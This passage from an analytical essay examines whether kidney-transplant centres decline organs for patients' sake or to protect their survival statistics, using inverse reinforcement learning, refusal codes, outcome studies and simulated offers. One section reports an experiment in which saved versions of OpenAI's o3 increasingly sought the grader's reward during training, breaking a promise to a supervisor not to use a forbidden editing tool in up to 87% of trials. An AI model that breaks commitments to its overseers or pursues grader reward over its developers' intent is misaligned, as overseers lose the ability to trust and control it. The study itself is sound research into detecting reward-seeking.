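Such a comparison does not separate values from incentives, however. The reward that the experts share in these theorems includes everything that drives them, which for a transplant centre is $v-c$. Observing a hundred centres with the same $v$ and the same $c$ could identify $v-c$ perfectly without identifying $v$ or $c$ separately.

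Rolland and colleagues also prove a negative result. If part of the situation changes regardless of what the expert does, no number of experts can identify the reward. The supply of donors is a reasonable example. A centre can't affect whether a region has many donors this month, so a reward for being in a month with many donors would never change its answers to offers. This gap is often harmless. In a simulated grid where the wind pushed an agent off course, four experts under different winds were not enough to identify the reward, but the reward learned from them was good enough to train an agent for winds that none of them had faced. In a model of company investment, the learner could recover the exact reward after the researchers specified that it was a weighted sum of three known features.

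Observing one expert as the environment changes can also replace observing several experts, provided the reward stays fixed. A new allocation rule changes the flow of offers and could therefore help to identify $v-c$, while a new penalty helps to separate $v$ from $c$. American centres faced both kinds of change between 2019 and 2021, which makes it hard to use either.

Real experts may not share a reward. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, allow for this by starting from a prior, an assumption about how closely related the experts' goals are likely to be. For transplant centres, the choice of prior could decide the result. An analyst who assumes that surgeons everywhere want much the same for their patients will tend to attribute differences between centres to incentives, while one who assumes similar incentives will tend to attribute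 them to values.

### Differences between American centres

Chiang and colleagues measured how large those differences are. They examined offers made to 193 centres that mainly treat adults between April 2021 and December 2023, from 28,498 donors who each had at least one kidney eventually transplanted. They called a kidney suboptimal if it had any of several features, such as a donor aged over 60, a KDPI above 85% or more than 24 hours in cold storage. By this broad definition, 72.6% of the transplants used a suboptimal kidney. The median centre accepted 7.2% of the donors with suboptimal kidneys it was offered, and 12.5% of the others.

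The study compared centres using the median odds ratio, which is the median result of picking two centres at random and dividing the higher odds of accepting a certain kind of donor by the lower. It was 2.06 for donors with a raised risk of infection, 2.52 for those with a KDPI above 85%, and 4.86 for those whose kidneys had spent more than 36 hours in cold storage. On the log-odds scale, the KDPI figure is a gap of 0.92 between two typical centres, more than half of Centre One's penalty for a 60-year-old donor.

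The figure for cold storage needs some caution because Chiang and colleagues knew only how long each kidney had been stored by the time of the transplant. A centre that declined a kidney after five hours is therefore counted as having refused one stored for 36 hours. About two-thirds of the refusals were also for patients ranked below the eventual recipient, and those patients would not have received the kidney anyway.

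All these centres worked under the same national rules, so the rules alone can't explain why they differed. Each centre's position relative to a threshold or its resources might explain the differences. Chiang and colleagues suggest that remote centres may lack the capacity to look after patients whose new kidneys are slow to start working, and they allow that both cautious and bold centres could be giving appropriate care.

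A centre's willingness to use donors with a raised infection risk had a correlation of 0.83 with its willingness to use donors whose hearts had stopped, but only 0.67 with its willingness to accept long cold storage. If centres differed only in how much they feared a failed graft, the most fearful would be the most reluctant about every risky kind of kidney. The data only partly fit this pattern, so centres probably differ for several reasons, although chance variation would also lower the correlations.

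The algebra shows why comparing centres is weaker than observing a change at one of them. For centres A and B,

$$L_A - L_B = (v_A - v_B) - (c_A - c_B)$$

To infer a difference in incentives from two centres' decisions about the same kidney, an analyst must assume that both centres value it equally. Comparing one centre's decisions before and after its incentives change requires only that its own valuation stayed the same over that period.

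One centre rarely provides enough data. The median centre in the study received offers from 423 donors with a KDPI above 85% in 33 months and accepted 9. If it had felt a penalty of 1.5 points and the regulator had halved it, the centre would have accepted about 19 in the next 33 months. The estimated penalty would have a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way, which is more than the penalty itself. Researchers therefore have to pool data from several centres, and the safest way is to compare how much each centre changed, as Ng did, rather than their levels.

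### French decisions applied to American kidneys

French transplant programmes face less regulatory scrutiny than American ones, so French decisions might show how surgeons behave when the penalty is smaller. Aubert and colleagues compared 156,089 kidneys recovered in the United States with 29,984 recovered in France between 2004 and 2014. In the United States, 17.9% of the kidneys went unused, compared with 9.1% in France, even though the French donors were older.

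For each country, they fitted a logistic model that predicted non-use from the Kidney Donor Risk Index (KDRI), the raw score behind the KDPI. They then drew a random number for each American kidney to decide whether it would have gone unused at the French rate for its score. Non-use fell to 6.8%, or 17,435 fewer unused kidneys over the period. They estimated from the survival of similar transplanted kidneys that these kidneys would have provided a total of 132,445 years of function within ten years of transplant. When they applied the American model to the French kidneys, non-use rose to 25.2%.

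| KDRI | Non-use, United States | Non-use, France | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 45% | 13% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 80% | 27% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 92% | 42% | 2.8 |

The gap widens as the risk rises, as it would if American centres were penalised for failed grafts and French centres weren't. But other differences between the countries could produce the same pattern. France prohibits biopsies of donor kidneys before transplant, while American centres often rely on them, and poor kidneys are more likely to have discouraging results. Aubert and colleagues acknowledge that low-quality kidneys may also do worse after transplant in the United States, in which case American surgeons would be right to value them less.

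The supply of kidneys also differs between the two countries. In 2021, 28.3% of kidney donors in France were over 65, compared with 6.0% in the United States, according to *Donor Characteristics Associated With Graft Loss and Delayed Graft Function* (2025). An American surgeon who declines a kidney from a 70-year-old is therefore more likely than a French surgeon to be offered one from a younger donor next. In an optimal stopping model, this difference would make American surgeons choosier even if surgeons in both countries had the same values and no regulator.

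Finally, a kidney goes unused only if every centre offered it in the match run declines. Suppose 20 centres consider a kidney independently. Non-use of 45% then means that each centre accepts about 4% of such kidneys, and non-use of 13% that each accepts about 10%. National non-use would also change if an organisation could reach more or fewer centres before the kidney deteriorates, even if no surgeon decided differently.

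The simulation therefore gives a good idea of what American patients might gain if American centres behaved like French ones, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from regulation. Giving doctors in different systems the same cases would remove the difference in supply. A survey of hypothetical kidney offers for children, *Factors influencing the acceptance of deceased donor kidney transplant offers in children* (2026), found similar decisions inside and outside Eurotransplant, an organisation that allocates organs across several European countries. The odds ratio for rejection was 1.06, but the confidence interval ran from 0.57 to 1.96, so a large difference remains possible. Survey answers can't harm a centre's statistics, so they might not reflect the pressure that researchers want to measure.

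### An experiment on AI models

Developers of AI models face a version of the two-centre problem. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend will behave the same as one whose goal is a high score whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained each model further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents that described what the grader rewards but not how any AI behaves.

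In early attempts, Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what a single party preferred. These attempts failed because the models treated that party's preference as evidence of what the others wanted, an effect they call belief transfer. For example, a model that learned that the grader likes a certain coding style might adopt it to please the grader, or because it inferred that users like it too.

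They solved the problem by adding a second party that wants the opposite of what the grader wants, so that a model cannot please both. In one copy the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and the developer's leadership prefers single ones, and in the other copy the preferences are reversed. Let $b$ be the model's own leaning towards double quotation marks, and let $w_G$ and $w_D$ be the pull of the grader and of the developer. In a simple additive model, the log-odds of using double marks are $b + w_G - w_D$ in the first copy and $b - w_G + w_D$ in the second. The difference is

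$$L_1 - L_2 = 2(w_G - w_D)$$

The model's own leaning cancels out, as the value to the patient did for Centre One. A positive result means the grader has more influence than the developer.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one the user and one the developer. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks it was mostly right, but the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader, possibly because its training had been the least successful.

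They then studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 24% of the time if it believed the reverse. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap in log-odds grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence on the model also grew during training, while the model's behavior in conflicts between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

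Surgeons might internalise a long-standing penalty until removing it no longer affects their decisions. In o3, longer exposure to grading instead made behaviour depend more on the model's estimate of what the grader would reward. This evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks, and it doesn't show which of the two happens to people. But it suggests that a long-standing incentive can strengthen the habit of looking for what earns a reward, as well as the particular behaviour that earned it.

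This design gives researchers more control than any record of surgeons' decisions could. The two copies have the same history, so they differ only because of the extra training. The researchers choose which beliefs to instil, can make the grader's preferences conflict directly with the developer's, and can repeat each test hundreds of times. They can also test the method on models built to have known aims, whereas nobody can create a surgeon who is certain to care only about survival statistics.

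Højmark and colleagues don't know how strongly a model holds an implanted belief, and they found that models sometimes failed to recall it during a task. If a model doesn't react, it may be indifferent to the grader, or the training may not have worked. The transplant calculation has the same weakness, because a centre that doesn't react to a changed penalty may be indifferent to it or unaware of the change.

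Belief transfer may also distort the evidence from real rule changes. When CMS relaxed its threshold in 2016, it explained that programmes might be avoiding usable organs. A surgeon who heard this could conclude that these kidneys were better for patients than she had thought, and accept more of them for that reason. The calculation would wrongly attribute those extra acceptances to the relaxed penalty. Højmark and colleagues could rule out the equivalent explanation because their documents also stated that the other party wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. CMS can't use the same check, because it would have to relax the penalty for using certain kidneys while persuading surgeons that those kidneys are bad for patients.

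## Separating the two by statements, outcomes and peer comparison

Regulators rarely change a penalty while everything else stays the same, so researchers also need evidence that doesn't depend on a rule change. They can ask surgeons why they declined a kidney, find out how the kidney did in another patient, or check what other surgeons did with similar offers. Each adds to the accept-or-decline record, but none directly shows a surgeon's motive.

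### The reasons that centres record

A centre that refuses an organ must pick a reason from a menu in the OPTN's computer system, and may add a second. Konigsburg (2021), in *Update to Refusal Codes*, explains why the OPTN decided to replace its 2004 menu. Of that menu's 28 codes, 21 together accounted for 5% of refusals, while "donor age or quality" accounted for 66%.

The new menu of refusal reasons came into use in December 2021. *24-Month Post-Implementation Monitoring Report* (Zehner, 2024) compared the two years before the change with the two years after, counting only refusals on match runs where someone eventually accepted an organ. Before the change, centres gave "donor age or quality" as the reason for 67.2% of kidney refusals. Afterwards, the most common reason was too much time in cold storage (21.4%), followed by unacceptable test results (15.4%), the donor's medical history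 (11.6%) and biopsy results (10.9%). Donor age, which now had its own code, accounted for 4.7%. Surgeons' motives can hardly have changed that much so suddenly, so the recorded reasons depend heavily on the menu.

None of the new codes covers the centre's performance record. A surgeon who declined a kidney to protect that record could report this only by choosing "Other, specify" and typing the reason into a system run for the OPTN, which also grades the centre. Citing the organ's quality is much easier, and it isn't a lie, because an old kidney's age is the reason it threatens the centre's statistics. The code records which feature of the kidney led to the refusal, but not why that feature mattered to the surgeon.

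A quality code is therefore very weak evidence about motives. Suppose a centre that cares only about its patients gives a quality code for 93% of its refusals, and a centre that cares only about its statistics does so for 95%. Someone who thought the two motives equally likely before reading the code should afterwards put the chance that the centre cares only about its statistics at 50.5%.

Quality codes may reveal little about an organ's quality. Husain and colleagues, in *Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes*, found that centres cited organ or donor quality for 94.3% of refusals of kidneys with a KDPI above 90%, but also for 87.1% of refusals of kidneys with a KDPI of 10% or less. Some of those low-KDPI kidneys presumably had faults that the index doesn't measure, which might be why centres declined them, but all of the low-KDPI kidneys eventually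 went to another patient.

Refusal codes should be better at identifying a shortage of capacity, since a surgeon has less reason to hide it, but they may still undercount it. In Zehner's data, centres cited the availability of the transplant team or facility for only 0.07% of kidney refusals, which looks low given the staff shortages and fatigue that people in the field describe. A tired team can usually find a problem with the kidney and record that as the reason instead.

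More detailed menus help only partly. In minutes from OPTN (2024), the chair of its data committee said that the new codes gave better insight, but that the specific drivers of refusals were still hard to understand. The problem also occurs in Brazil, where Santiago and Garbi (2025), in *Analysis of outcomes and reasons for refusing organs*, found that the recorded reason depended on the person entering it and was generic in most cases.

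The pattern of refusals may be more informative than the codes. *Insights from Refusal Patterns for Deceased Donor Kidney Offers* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that a centre refuses a kidney for a single patient because of concerns specific to that patient, but for many patients at the same time because of concerns about the kidney. The pattern could therefore help to separate these two kinds of reason. It doesn't separate values from incentives, because a centre worried about its survival figures would also refuse a risky kidney for all its patients at once.

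### Surveys and simulated offers

Researchers can use a survey to ask questions that the menu leaves out. For example, they could ask surgeons what a centre should do with a certain kidney and then what their own centre would do. A gap between the answers would suggest that something other than the surgeons' values affects the decision, although it might be a shortage of staff rather than an incentive.

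Survey answers are useful only if people would give much the same answers again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, which analysed answers from 52 people, participants gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time when nearly everyone favoured the same patient, but only 86–88% of the time when the pair divided the group. Participants also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, which suggests that they found these decisions difficult and were not answering carelessly.

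*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. Some participants relied more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what they thought. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations and researchers need data on people's reasons.

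Transplant surgeons may be more consistent than members of the public, but incentives are likely to matter in close cases, where surgeons are least consistent. Someone who gives their less usual answer 15% of the time will contradict themselves in about 26% of pairs of answers ($2 \times 0.15 \times 0.85$). If a surgeon declines a kidney when the centre's statistics are at stake and accepts it when they aren't, the difference could easily be due to chance. To detect an effect of incentives, researchers would need many answers, with the stakes assigned at random.

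In *DonorNet and Biases in Decision-Making*, Stewart, Lindemans and colleagues (2018) sent the same 20 hypothetical kidney offers to 68 doctors, 46 of them surgeons, using a simulator built by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the contractor that ran the OPTN's systems. In a random half of the design, the simulator hid the patient's place on the match run and the earlier refusals. This is the experiment needed to separate copying from faults that every surgeon can see.

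Doctors accepted 63.5% of offers when this information was hidden and 61.5% when they could see it. The odds ratio was 1.13, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 1.79, so the result is inconclusive. Zhang's estimate for kidneys implies an odds ratio of about 1.5 for ignoring thirty earlier refusals, which is within that interval.

The differences between doctors were much clearer. One accepted 11% of the offers and another 95%. Variation between doctors at the same centre was about ten times as large as variation between centres. A performance measure applies to a whole centre, so it can't easily explain why colleagues disagree about the same kidney, unless some fear it more than others. But only 11 centres had more than one participant, and the offers were hypothetical, which may have removed the incentive that makes centres differ in practice.

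Mansy, Case and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Kidney Allograft Decision Making*, used the same simulator at a single centre, Scripps in California. Staff received 22 hypothetical offers in the summer of 2019 and accepted 42.7% of them, compared with 55.5% in a larger study across several centres. They then reviewed the results together and discussed how to make their decisions more consistent. When they answered the same offers again three months later, they accepted 70.0%.

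That is a rise of 1.14 points in log-odds, about three-quarters of Centre One's penalty for a kidney from a 60-year-old donor. Mansy and colleagues think the discussion probably caused it. If so, much of the original caution came from beliefs or habits that a conversation could change. However, only five people completed both rounds, there was no comparison group, and the staff knew the first round had made them look cautious. Between the two rounds, CMS also published its rule ending the outcomes requirement, so the incentive may have changed too.

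Neither simulation varied what the centre stood to lose. A researcher could vary it by adding a randomly chosen note to each offer, stating whether the transplant would count in the centre's next report. If Centre One's surgeons believed the notes, the weight on each year of donor age would shrink from −0.095 to −0.02 when the transplant didn't count. Centre Two's weight would stay at −0.095.

An experiment as large and precise as Stewart and colleagues' would have a margin of error of about 0.46 points of log-odds. It would easily detect a penalty of 1.5 points, but could miss one of 0.33, the size of the effect that Ng found at centres on the CMS threshold. Giving every doctor both kinds of note would improve precision, because each doctor would serve as their own comparison. It would also make the purpose of the experiment easier to guess, and doctors who guessed it might give whichever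 answers looked best.

### How declined organs do in other patients

Outcomes provide a test that doesn't rely on surgeons' accounts of themselves. Let $Y_1$ be the years of good health a patient would have with the offered kidney, and $Y_0$ the years she would have if she kept waiting, including any from a later transplant. A centre that cares only about its patients and forecasts correctly will decline a kidney only when it expects waiting to be at least as good. Averaged over all declined offers, this means

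$$\mathbb{E}[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid \text{declined}] \le 0$$

Nobody can observe $Y_1$ for a patient who didn't get the kidney. Researchers can estimate it from a similar patient who received the kidney elsewhere, and estimate $Y_0$ from the outcomes of patients who were passed over. If the declined kidneys gave clearly more years than waiting did, patient benefit alone doesn't explain the refusals well.

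A centre can pass this test and still have made many bad refusals. Suppose that 80 of 100 declined kidneys would each have shortened the patient's life by a year and the other 20 would each have lengthened it by two. The average effect of transplanting them would have been −0.4 years, as the test requires, but 20 patients each lost two years of life.

The largest kidney study provides some of the evidence needed to separate values from incentives. Among the 280,041 candidates that Husain and colleagues followed, those who died on the waiting list had received a median of 16 offers, compared with 17 for those who got a deceased donor's kidney. Yet 59.4% of those who died had diabetes, compared with 36.0% of those recipients, so centres could have foreseen some of the danger of waiting. Diabetes also makes surgery riskier, but centres cited the patient's condition or circumstances for fewer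 than 3% of refusals.

In Columbia University's account of the study, Mohan argues that the kidneys' later performance gives reason to doubt the refusals, since 93% of transplanted kidneys still work after a year and 75% after five years. These figures show that the kidneys were usable, but the test also requires comparing the outcomes of transplant with those of waiting.

Researchers found similar patterns in livers and hearts. *Liver transplant center variability in accepting organ offers* (Goldberg, French and colleagues, 2015) covers 23,740 livers offered between 2007 and 2013, all of which someone eventually received. Centres accepted 37.4% of them for the patient ranked first. After adjustment for liver quality and the severity of the patient's illness, centres' rates ranged from 15.7% to 58.1%. Each fall of five percentage points in a centre's rate went with 27% higher odds that its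 patients would die waiting. Five-year graft survival differed by only four percentage points between livers accepted for the first patient and those that went to someone lower on the list. Goldberg told Penn Medicine that centres within a few miles of each other differed dramatically, and the differences remained among the best livers, so local supply is unlikely to explain them all.

*Transplant Center Variability in Organ Offer Acceptance and Mortality* (Choi, Mulvihill and colleagues, 2020) examined 19,703 hearts. Centres accepted 32.0% of them for the first patient offered the heart, and adjusted acceptance rates ranged from 12.3% to 61.5% across centres. An acceptance rate ten percentage points higher was associated with a 27% lower risk of death on the waiting list. Five-year survival was about the same for patients who received a heart previously declined for someone else as for those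 whose heart was accepted at the first offer.

These studies come closer to the full test because they examine both the declined organs and the patients left waiting, but they don't match each patient who was passed over with a similar patient who received the organ. Centres that accept few organs may also have sicker patients or weaker care in ways that the data don't capture.

The same idea applies to individual features of an organ. Medical Xpress (2020) reported a study of donor hearts in which the donor's age, body mass index and two medical measurements strongly predicted non-use but were not associated with recipient deaths. If surgeons avoid a feature that doesn't harm patients, they may have some other reason. However, surgeons may accept an older heart only when everything else about it is excellent. Older hearts would then do well among those transplanted, even if age is dangerous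 in general.

Kidneys allow a closer comparison because most donors have two. When a centre transplants one and the other goes unused, both come from a donor of the same age and medical history. Sharif cites research in which, for some groups of these pairs, more than 90% of the transplanted kidneys were still working after a year, not counting patients who died. In a larger American comparison, 7,625 donors had one kidney transplanted and one unused. Among the transplanted kidneys with a KDPI of 60% or more, 83% were working after one year and 51% after five, compared with 87% and 58% when both of a donor's kidneys were used.

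The recorded reason for not using the second kidney was biopsy findings, a lack of interested recipients or the donor's history in 42% of cases, and the two kidneys would usually share these problems. Anatomical problems, damage and long storage, which can affect one kidney alone, accounted for about 30%. Surgeons presumably used the better kidney of each pair, so its results probably overstate how well the unused one would have done.

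### Objections to the outcome test

Every study of declined organs that were later transplanted elsewhere has a selection problem. Suppose a centre declines 100 kidneys. Half are sound and would each add two years to a patient's life, and half have a hidden fault and would each take away three. The centre can't tell them apart, so it is right to decline them all, because transplanting them would take away half a year on average. Biopsy results then arrive, and other centres transplant 45 of the sound kidneys and 10 of the faulty ones. Those 55 kidneys add 1.1 years on average. An analyst who looked only at them would wrongly conclude that the first centre had acted against its patients' interests.

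Patients and centres also differ in ways that the records omit. A kidney may suit a small, inactive 70-year-old but not meet the needs of a heavier man of the same age. A centre with an experienced surgeon can use a kidney with damaged arteries that another centre would be right to refuse.

Whether declining a kidney is right also depends on what the patient can expect if she waits. Suppose a kidney would give her eight years. If she declines it, she has a 70% chance of a better kidney and twelve years, and a 30% chance of no kidney and three years. Waiting gives her 9.3 years on average, so declining is the right choice, even though three in ten patients like her will never have a transplant. A fair test of such decisions has to include everyone who waited, from the date of the offer, and not just those who died.

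Even if the centre clearly failed the test, that wouldn't show it was protecting its statistics. A mistaken forecast, a surgeon's fear of losing a patient in surgery or a full operating theatre could each lead a centre to decline kidneys that would have helped its patients.

Researchers could look for an incentive more directly by comparing kidneys that offer patients the same number of extra years but carry different risks of failing in the first year. A centre that considered only those years would accept both kinds equally often, while a centre graded on first-year survival would be more reluctant to take the riskier ones. But a surgeon who overestimated early failures would also be more reluctant to take them. Surgeons may well do this, since Sharif cites a review of 27 studies, none of them about transplants, in which surgeons consistently predicted more deaths within 30 days of surgery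 than occurred. Asking surgeons for a forecast at the time of each refusal, and later checking it against results, would help to separate the incentive from overestimation.

### Comparing experts with their peers

Another approach treats decisions that most colleagues would not have made as mistakes and removes them before learning a reward. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, using intensive care records from a Boston hospital. They studied 4,488 patients with dangerously low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

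In the first stage, they applied maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to all the records. They then used the resulting reward to score each patient's course of treatment:

$$C = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[r_{\text{chosen}}(t) - r_{\text{best}}(t)\big]\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of decisions, $r_{\text{chosen}}$ is the expected reward of what the doctors did, and $r_{\text{best}}$ is the expected reward of the best available action. A score of 1 means every decision was the best available by the first-stage reward, and lower scores mean larger departures from the best actions. In the second stage, the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring half of the cases and learned a new reward from the rest. They assumed that a course of treatment with some visible mistakes probably contains others that are harder to see.

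Removing these cases changed the learned reward and some of the recommended treatments. For patients with low blood pressure, the reward tended to rise in the conditions where the recommendation changed. Black patients in that group stood to gain more than white patients from the treatment that most doctors favoured. But Bovenzi and colleagues measured these gains by the learned reward, not by patients' health. The discarded cases had no detectable association with death in hospital for either condition. They point out that death is a crude measure of care, but there is still little independent evidence that the discarded decisions were worse.

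The method also assumes a clear consensus about good treatment, which they acknowledge may not exist, and for organ offers it often doesn't. Chiang and colleagues found that, for kidneys with a KDPI above 85% and more than 24 hours in cold storage, the odds of acceptance typically differed by a factor of 3.58 between two randomly chosen American centres. *Excellence in Organ Utilisation* reports that UK centres' decline rates for one class of donor hearts range from 53% to 88%.

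A strong consensus can be worse than none if everyone faces the same incentive. Suppose surgeons at ten centres all value a kidney from a 60-year-old donor at +1.0 for the patient. Nine centres face the full penalty of 1.5 points and accept 38% of these kidneys. The tenth faces no penalty, so it acts on the patient's value alone and accepts 73%. Together they accept 41.5%, so the first stage gives acceptance a reward of −0.34 and counts every acceptance as a mistake. The tenth centre scores worst because it accepts the most. If the analyst removes its record, the second stage gives a reward of −0.5, which is even further from the patient's value.

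The result would be better if only one of the ten centres faced the penalty. The cautious centre would then be the outlier, and removing it would bring the learned reward closer to the patients' interest. Comparing peers can therefore correct for a pressure that affects a few of them, such as a centre close to a citation, but not one that affects most of them. In the Boston data, all the doctors worked at one hospital, so any pressure from the hospital would have become part of the consensus.

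Peers are more useful as evidence about incentives when they face different ones, as American centres far from a citation and French centres do.

### Combining the evidence on one kidney

In the earlier example, the surgeon on call declined a kidney with a KDPI of 87% for the 61-year-old woman. Suppose another centre transplanted it into a man of 63. To work out why the surgeon refused, an investigator starts by giving each of the five explanations a probability of 20%. For each new piece of evidence, the investigator multiplies each probability by how likely the evidence would be under that explanation, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The likelihoods here are invented.

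The surgeon recorded the donor's medical history as the reason. A surgeon would record a code like this 90% of the time under four of the explanations, and 30% of the time if the reason were a shortage of capacity, which has its own codes.

The investigator then compares outcomes across many similar kidneys and patients, because one success in a 63-year-old man proves little. The comparison follows every patient from the date of the offer and includes later transplants. In this comparison, accepting gave more years of life than waiting. The chance of this result is 20% if the refusal served the patient's interest and 60% if it did not.

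Nearby peer centres with no risk of a citation accept most kidneys like this one. The chance of seeing this is 30% if the refusal served the patient, 70% if it reflected an incentive that those centres don't face, and 50% under the other explanations.

Finally, the surgeon answers a long series of simulated offers in which this kidney appears twice. She declines it when a note states that the result will count in the centre's report, and accepts it when the note states that it won't. A surgeon who is indifferent to the report but gives an unusual answer 15% of the time would produce this pattern about 13% of the time. For a surgeon influenced by the report, the investigator estimates the chance at 60%, because some surgeons would hide the motive or no longer notice it.

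| Explanation | After the code | After outcomes | After peers | After the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's interest | 23% | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| The clinician's own values | 23% | 27% | 25% | 11% |
| An institutional incentive | 23% | 27% | 36% | 72% |
| A mistaken belief | 23% | 27% | 25% | 11% |
| A shortage of capacity | 8% | 9% | 8% | 4% |

The code mainly makes it less likely that the surgeon declined for lack of capacity, and the outcomes make it less likely that the surgeon declined in the patient's interest. Only the peer comparison and the simulation favour an incentive over the surgeon's own values or a mistaken belief, and the simulation does so more strongly. The calculation also treats the four pieces of evidence as independent, so it counts some of the evidence twice if the peers accept these kidneys because they have read the same outcome studies.

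If the surgeon had declined the kidney in both versions of the simulated offer, the probability that an incentive explained her decision would have fallen to about 21%, assuming that a surgeon moved by the report would decline both 30% of the time. Her own values and a mistaken belief would have been the more likely explanations, at about 36% each. To choose between them, the investigator could ask her how many years she expected the patient to live with the kidney and without it. If she thought the kidney would shorten the patient's life, the outcome data suggest that she was mistaken. If she expected it to help and declined anyway, a wrong forecast can't be the reason.

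## Which inferred motives a decision system should follow

Suppose researchers have separated the motives of surgeons at Centre One. The surgeons value a kidney from a 60-year-old donor at +1.0 for a typical patient, but subtract 1.5 for the effect on the centre's grade. A developer building a system to advise the centre on offers must still decide whether to include that penalty. The system would advise accepting the kidney at +1.0, but refusing it if the penalty lowers the score to −0.5. More data won't settle the choice, because it depends on what the system is for.

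The developer could follow the stated policy, the experts' practice, the experts' values with the incentives removed, or the patient's own preferences.

### The stated policy

The best reason to follow the stated policy is that it is public. Anyone can read the OPTN's rules and comment on proposed changes, and an outsider can check whether a system obeyed them. Nobody can do that with the weight a surgeon privately gives to each factor. The main objection is that the policy covers too little. For example, the rules allow Centre One to either accept or decline the kidney.

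*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) treats gaps like this as normal and compares an AI system's reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would specify the right action in every situation, and economists have long accepted that nobody can write one. In the paper's example, a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase in its path because its reward doesn't mention vases. A worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, but she walks around the vase because she knows that her employer, a court or her neighbours would hold the damage against her. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will need a similar ability to consult norms outside their written rewards.

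For organ offers, one implied term is surely that a centre shouldn't refuse a kidney that would help its patient just to improve its own statistics. No OPTN rule forbids such a refusal, but a surgeon would hardly tell the patient that this was the reason.

### The experts' practice

Experts may use knowledge that isn't written in any policy. For example, a surgeon might notice a damaged artery or remember how small patients did with large kidneys. A system that copies the surgeon's decisions can benefit from some of this knowledge, but it also copies the surgeon's mistakes and the penalty's effect on those decisions.

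A developer could try to avoid this by copying only an admired institution. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose learning what fairness means from the past decisions of, say, a university admissions board with a reputation for being fair. They write the board's reward as a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 R_{\text{accuracy}} + w_2 R_{\text{parity}} + w_3 R_{\text{opportunity}}$$

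The first term rewards correct predictions. The second penalises a gap between two groups' acceptance rates, and the third penalises the same gap among qualified applicants only. The method searches for weights that would lead a new classifier to treat the groups much as the board did. Another institution can then apply those weights to its own applicants.

Blandin and Kash also address a problem that arises in transplantation. The board makes mistakes because it doesn't know who will succeed, and a learner with access to the outcomes might treat those mistakes as deliberate choices. They prevent this by requiring the learned classifier to treat people with the same recorded features alike, whatever happened to them later. Without a similar restriction, if a surgeon declined a kidney that later did well, a learner might infer that the surgeon wanted the patient to go without it.

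Blandin and Kash tested their method using four algorithms with known aims as the experts. They learned weights from income data in Massachusetts and applied them to Mississippi, where the resulting classifiers usually matched the experts' fairness better than models that copied the Massachusetts predictions directly. This is good evidence that the method can recover aims of the kind it assumes, but it doesn't show that a human board has such aims. Blandin and Kash acknowledge that the method would also learn an expert's bias, and that several reward functions may explain the same decisions.

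Choosing which institution's decisions the system learns from is the main moral decision here. A developer who picks the transplant centre with the best survival figures might be picking the most cautious one.

### The experts' values without the incentives

When people say that a system should learn what doctors are trying to achieve, most probably mean that it should remove the penalty and keep the rest. Doing so preserves the surgeons' knowledge of kidneys and patients, and at Centre One it gives the answer that the surgeons think is better for the patient.

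However, it assumes that surgeons have values apart from the incentives. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt this for choices that a community cares about, where they suggest a person's preferences may be "the outcome of the process of evaluating likely community responses". A surgeon who has spent twenty years under one regulator may have no earlier, uninfluenced values to recover. Removing the incentive also leaves in place the surgeon's own dread of a death in the operating theatre, which the patient may not share.

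### The patient's own preferences

The patient bears the consequences of the decision, and two patients with the same prospects can reasonably want different things. Suppose accepting a kidney would give a patient eight years of life off dialysis, while waiting would give her nine years on average, three of them on dialysis. If she values every year equally, she should wait. If she values a year on dialysis half as much as a year off it, waiting is worth only 7.5 years off dialysis to her, and she should accept the kidney. A record of surgeons' decisions doesn't show how she values a year on dialysis, so someone has to ask her.

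In *Out of Sequence Offers*, the economists Ashlagi and Roth recommend asking each patient whether they would rather wait a long time for a high-quality kidney or get a lower-quality one quickly, partly because this would help OPOs find a willing recipient sooner. They note that a patient's answer may change over time.

The main difficulty with following patients' preferences is that patients learn about kidneys largely from their centres. If a cautious centre tells a patient that older kidneys do badly, she may say she doesn't want one, and her preference will then reflect the centre's incentive. A system could instead estimate what she would want if she were better informed, but it would need information from outside the centre. Her preferences also can't settle who should be offered a kidney, since other patients want it too. They should count for much more once the match run has reached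 her and the question is whether to accept.

### When the penalty serves the public

Regulators introduced survival measures to protect patients from programmes whose transplants fail too often. A developer who removes the penalty from a learned reward may remove that protection as well.

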